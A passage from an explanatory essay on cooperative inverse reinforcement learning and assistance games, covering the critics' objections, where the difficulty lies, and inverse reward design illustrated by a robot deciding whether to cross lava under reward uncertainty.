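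Hadfield-Menell acknowledged this problem too. He told Filan that if θ describes what would be good for someone overall, it may well be fixed, but the person probably doesn't know it at the start of the game. They probably do know what they feel like today, but that will change. CIRL assumes that θ is fixed and that the person knows it. Some later games relax one of these assumptions, including one in which a person has to try coffee to find out whether they like it. These games still assume there is a reward to learn about, so they don't resolve Berlin's objection.

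### Finding the difficulty

Critics and defenders of CIRL agree more than their tone suggests. Shah says that nobody knows how to specify the reward space and the human model, and the critics say that specifying them is nearly all of the problem. Vendrov, who defended the approach against the argument from fully updated deference, wasn't sure whether it made real conceptual progress or reduced a hard problem to an impossible one.

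Identifying where the difficulty lies is itself a result. In an assistance game, an assistant with the right prior and human model asks useful questions, learns from corrections and defers when that is best for the human, all without separate rules. If the prior or the human model is wrong in a way that learning can't repair, all of these behaviours can fail together. This gives researchers less reason to write a rule for each kind of good behaviour and more reason to study how people's actions relate to what they want. Hadfield-Menell similarly said in 2021 that the field should invest heavily in methods for estimating uncertainty about people's goals.

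Researchers have already identified smaller problems within this difficulty, which matters because the result would be worth little if the difficulty were impossible to work on. Hadfield-Menell described one of these problems, inverse reward design, to Filan. Engineers usually write down a reward function and test it in a particular environment. A robot could treat that function as evidence about what the engineers want rather than as a complete statement of it.

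Suppose engineers test a robot in a park with dirt paths, grass and pots of gold, then send it to Hawaii, where there is lava. The reward function may contain a number for lava, but the engineers had no reason to get it right, since it made no difference in the park, so the robot should be uncertain about lava's true value. Suppose it thinks that crossing the lava could be worth anything from −20 to 20, with an average of 0, and that going around is worth −4. A robot that maximises the average will walk straight through, while a cautious robot that compares the worst cases, −20 and −4, will go around.

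Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at cautious planning failed completely, and it took him a long time to find out why. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what a person would do, so behaviour can't reveal the constant. Each reward function the robot considered included an arbitrary constant, and these constants often determined which case looked worst. To fix this, he had to choose a reference point to which every reward function gave the same value. That choice also determines what the robot falls back on when it is very unsure. The robot can't learn the right fallback from its uncertain rewards, so a designer has to supply it.
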